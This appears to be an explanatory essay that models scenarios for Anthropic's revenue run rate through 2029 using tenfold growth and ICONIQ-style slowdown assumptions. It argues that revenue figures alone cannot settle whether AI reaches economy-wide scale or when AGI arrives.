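Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $47 billion in May 2026. If it grew tenfold every year, it would reach $470 billion in May 2027, $4.7 trillion in May 2028 and $47 trillion in May 2029. That last figure is more than 40% of what the whole world now produces in a year, about $111 trillion. The run rate would pass that total by autumn 2029.

AI revenue growth will either slow well before AI takes over much of the economy, or continue until it does and total output rises enormously. Revenue so far fits both possibilities, so we can't tell from the curve which will happen.

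Growth usually slows as companies get bigger. JoshYou quotes a late-2025 analysis of OpenAI, which cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies. Their growth rates fell by between a third and a half each time their revenue doubled. If Anthropic started from tenfold growth, or 900% a year, and lost a third of its growth rate with each doubling, it would be growing 600% a year at $94 billion in revenue and 400% at $188 billion.

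| Assumption from May 2026 | Run rate in May 2029 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold growth every year | $47 trillion |
| Growth at the pace reported from early May to the end of July | $4 trillion |
| Tenfold at first, with the growth rate falling by a third per doubling | $2.6 trillion |
| Tenfold at first, with the growth rate falling by half per doubling | $1.1 trillion |

The same starting point gives results that differ by a factor of more than 40. The reported figures suggest a slowdown. Going from $45 billion to $65 billion in just under three months is a rate of a little over fourfold a year, down from about 80-fold in the first quarter. However, ICONIQ's pattern comes from much smaller companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have broken it before by continuing to grow more than 100% a year at a size where no earlier software company had done so.

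Anthropic's growth does not yet rule out the possibility that language models are merely the next internet or smartphone, whose leading companies came to earn around $1 trillion a year. With an ordinary slowdown, Anthropic would earn about that much in 2029, though it would still be growing, as the last row of the table shows. JoshYou is therefore too confident in thinking that its growth has already ruled this possibility out.

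Even a reliable revenue forecast would not give a date for AGI, because AI that does a job more cheaply than a person also earns less for doing it. Another participant in the debate estimated that the world spends $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. Both estimates came from an AI model and are little more than guesses, but they imply that AI could replace all knowledge work while earning only about $6 trillion a year. If competition pushed the price down to a hundredth of a human wage, revenue would be $350 billion a year, less than ten times the current combined run rates reported for OpenAI and Anthropic.

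Bouchard offered to bet that Anthropic's revenue run rate would still be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. At the pace reported between May and July, it would pass $200 billion only a few weeks before that date. Either result would help show how quickly growth is slowing. But $200 billion is less than 1% of what knowledge workers earn, so a company could reach it with AI that falls well short of AGI.
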